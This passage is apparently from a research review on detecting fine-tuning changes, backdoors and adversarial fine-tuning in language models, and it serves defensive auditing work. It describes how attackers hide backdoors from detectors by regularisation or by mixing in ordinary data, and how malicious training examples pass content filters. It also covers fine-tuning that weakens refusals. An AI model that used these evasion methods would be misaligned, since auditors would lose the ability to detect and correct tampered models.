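The misses came from a few techniques, most of them tested on only four scripts, so they show specific weaknesses but don't give a miss rate for real attacks. They were also a side effect of Foundation-Sec's extra training. Cisco, whose researchers ran the study, says this training covered cybersecurity in general and did not specifically target PowerShell classification.

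In the cases Fetterman examined most closely, parts of Foundation-Sec still responded to the malicious content, but later computation reversed their effect on the answer. As with the lost refusals, the model had the relevant information but used it poorly.

Llama's perfect record may partly reflect a tendency to call scripts malicious. Its errors on the original scripts were false alarms, and its average margin in favour of "malicious" was about twice Foundation-Sec's. The accuracy scores also come from a different prompt from the table's, one that told the models to judge a script's overall purpose. When Fetterman used that prompt on the rewritten scripts, Foundation-Sec caught all the substitutes for one command that it had missed before. But on a subset of 43 scripts with changed capitalisation, its misses rose from 5 to 12.

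Before testing any rewritten scripts, Fetterman replaced the internal representation of each command with a neutral average and measured how the models' confidence changed. For one download command, Llama became less confident that the scripts were malicious, while Foundation-Sec became more confident. Foundation-Sec later missed all four scripts that used a short form of this command. The check did not single out the other commands that caused misses, so it can suggest where to test first but can't show that a model has no weaknesses.

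### Reading the training topic from activations

Someone who has the weights of both models can also look for traces of fine-tuning without guessing which behaviour changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

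difference = average over texts of (fine-tuned activations − original activations)

They used the middle layer's activations. Suppose two of these activations change by (0.9, 0.2) on one text, (1.1, −0.3) on another and (1.0, 0.1) on a third. The average change is (1.0, 0.0). Averaging tends to cancel changes specific to one text and keep a change common to all of them.

To interpret the difference, the researchers inserted it into the model's activations on a short, unrelated prompt and recorded which tokens became most probable. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the most probable tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". They also added the difference to the activations while the fine-tuned model was generating text. A model trained on false facts about baking then answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe.

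Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts or bad advice, others on a secret word for a guessing game, and one to prefer cats. GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained to do, using a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Another language model, which was given the answer, graded GPT-5's conclusions from 1 to 5.

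| What the investigator had | Broad topic identified (grade 2 or higher) | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Every one of these models had an unusual training goal, so the 91% measures how well the investigator identified a topic. The test gives no false-alarm rate for models without such a goal.

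The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards baking on every input, much as a classifier trained on one repeated label leans towards that label on every image. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's values. This raised loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and lowered loss on unrelated text in two of them.

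Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents made a clear difference, and with 40,000 ordinary texts, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. An attacker who replays ordinary data to protect a model's accuracy may therefore hide this evidence too, though the model may also learn the attacker's intended behaviour less well.

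Researchers often test detection methods on a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, which serves as a stand-in for models that might acquire bad behaviour during broader training. Minder and colleagues warn that a method that works on these stand-ins may fail on more realistic models, because broad chat training left little or no readable trace. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the narrow dataset while making sure that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

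A later method, *Diff Mining* (2026), compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens on unrelated text. It can identify the training topic even when the data on that topic is mixed with normal-looking data. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared this approach with activation differences and with methods that examine changes in the weights. They tested the methods on language models with backdoors and scored each by how high it ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour. The best weight-based method ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

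An attacker can evade each approach. Regularisation that penalised changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts hid backdoors from the activation and output comparisons but had little effect on the best weight-based method. Other training choices hid them only from the weight-based methods. The scores overstate how easily an investigator would find a backdoor, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for.

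They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger just as high in these controls. The method had detected that the models had learned to recognize the trigger, which does not show that the trigger changes their behavior.

### Auditing a fine-tuning job

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an API have the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read training examples, question both models, write code and run a safety test before rating the risk from 0 to 10.

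Egler and colleagues used eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. The malicious models' individual training examples looked harmless enough to pass content filters, and some of these models behaved badly only on particular kinds of input. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits of malicious models raised an alarm at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models.

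| What the agent could use | Malicious fine-tuning detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The training data made the other tools more useful, because it could show what kind of input to try. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model usually doesn't have that data.

Combining several audits also helped. An agent that could read the training data and question both models detected 49.4% of the malicious cases, with no false alarms, when it reviewed ten earlier audits before giving its own rating. A single audit with the same tools detected 5.6%.

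The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only five harmless models. When the agent has all the tools, its 1% rate represents one false alarm in 100 audits. If that rate is accurate and one fine-tuning job in 100 is malicious, only about 36% of the agent's alarms would be correct.

The agent gave some harmless fine-tuning high ratings because it had found a real change in behaviour that the customer probably never intended. One model, trained on a language with little available text, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. A skilled auditor may also get a harmful answer from an unmodified model, so a single harmful answer is weak evidence of an attack.

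### Testing throughout fine-tuning

Most studies test a model only before and after fine-tuning. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) argues that this hides how well the model resisted tampering. A model that stays safe for 400 updates and then fails is harder to tamper with than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally unsafe.

Their framework fine-tunes a model for 500 updates on data meant to teach or restore dangerous biological knowledge, and tests it at the start and after every 100 updates. At each test it calculates

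resistance = safety × capability

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, so this test does not measure refusals. Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is the average resistance over the run.

Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, while their safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The score is about 0.40 for the first model, whose safety drops only after update 400, and about 0.20 for the second, whose safety drops within the first 100 updates. Comparing only the start and end would rate them the same.

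Multiplying the two measures also prevents a broken model from looking secure. Of the 11 models tested, the one with the lowest score had a built-in defence and averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability. It got about 8% of the biology questions right, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes partly recovered during fine-tuning before getting worse again. Each test had only 100 questions, so some of the smaller recoveries may be due to chance. They also tested the models only every 100 updates, so they couldn't tell whether a model failed at update 10 or update 90.

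More frequent checks can give an early warning. In one set of Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weaker refusals, the separation between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer had halved after 25 of the 200 updates. Harmful compliance had risen by 9 points by then, and by the end it had risen by 22.
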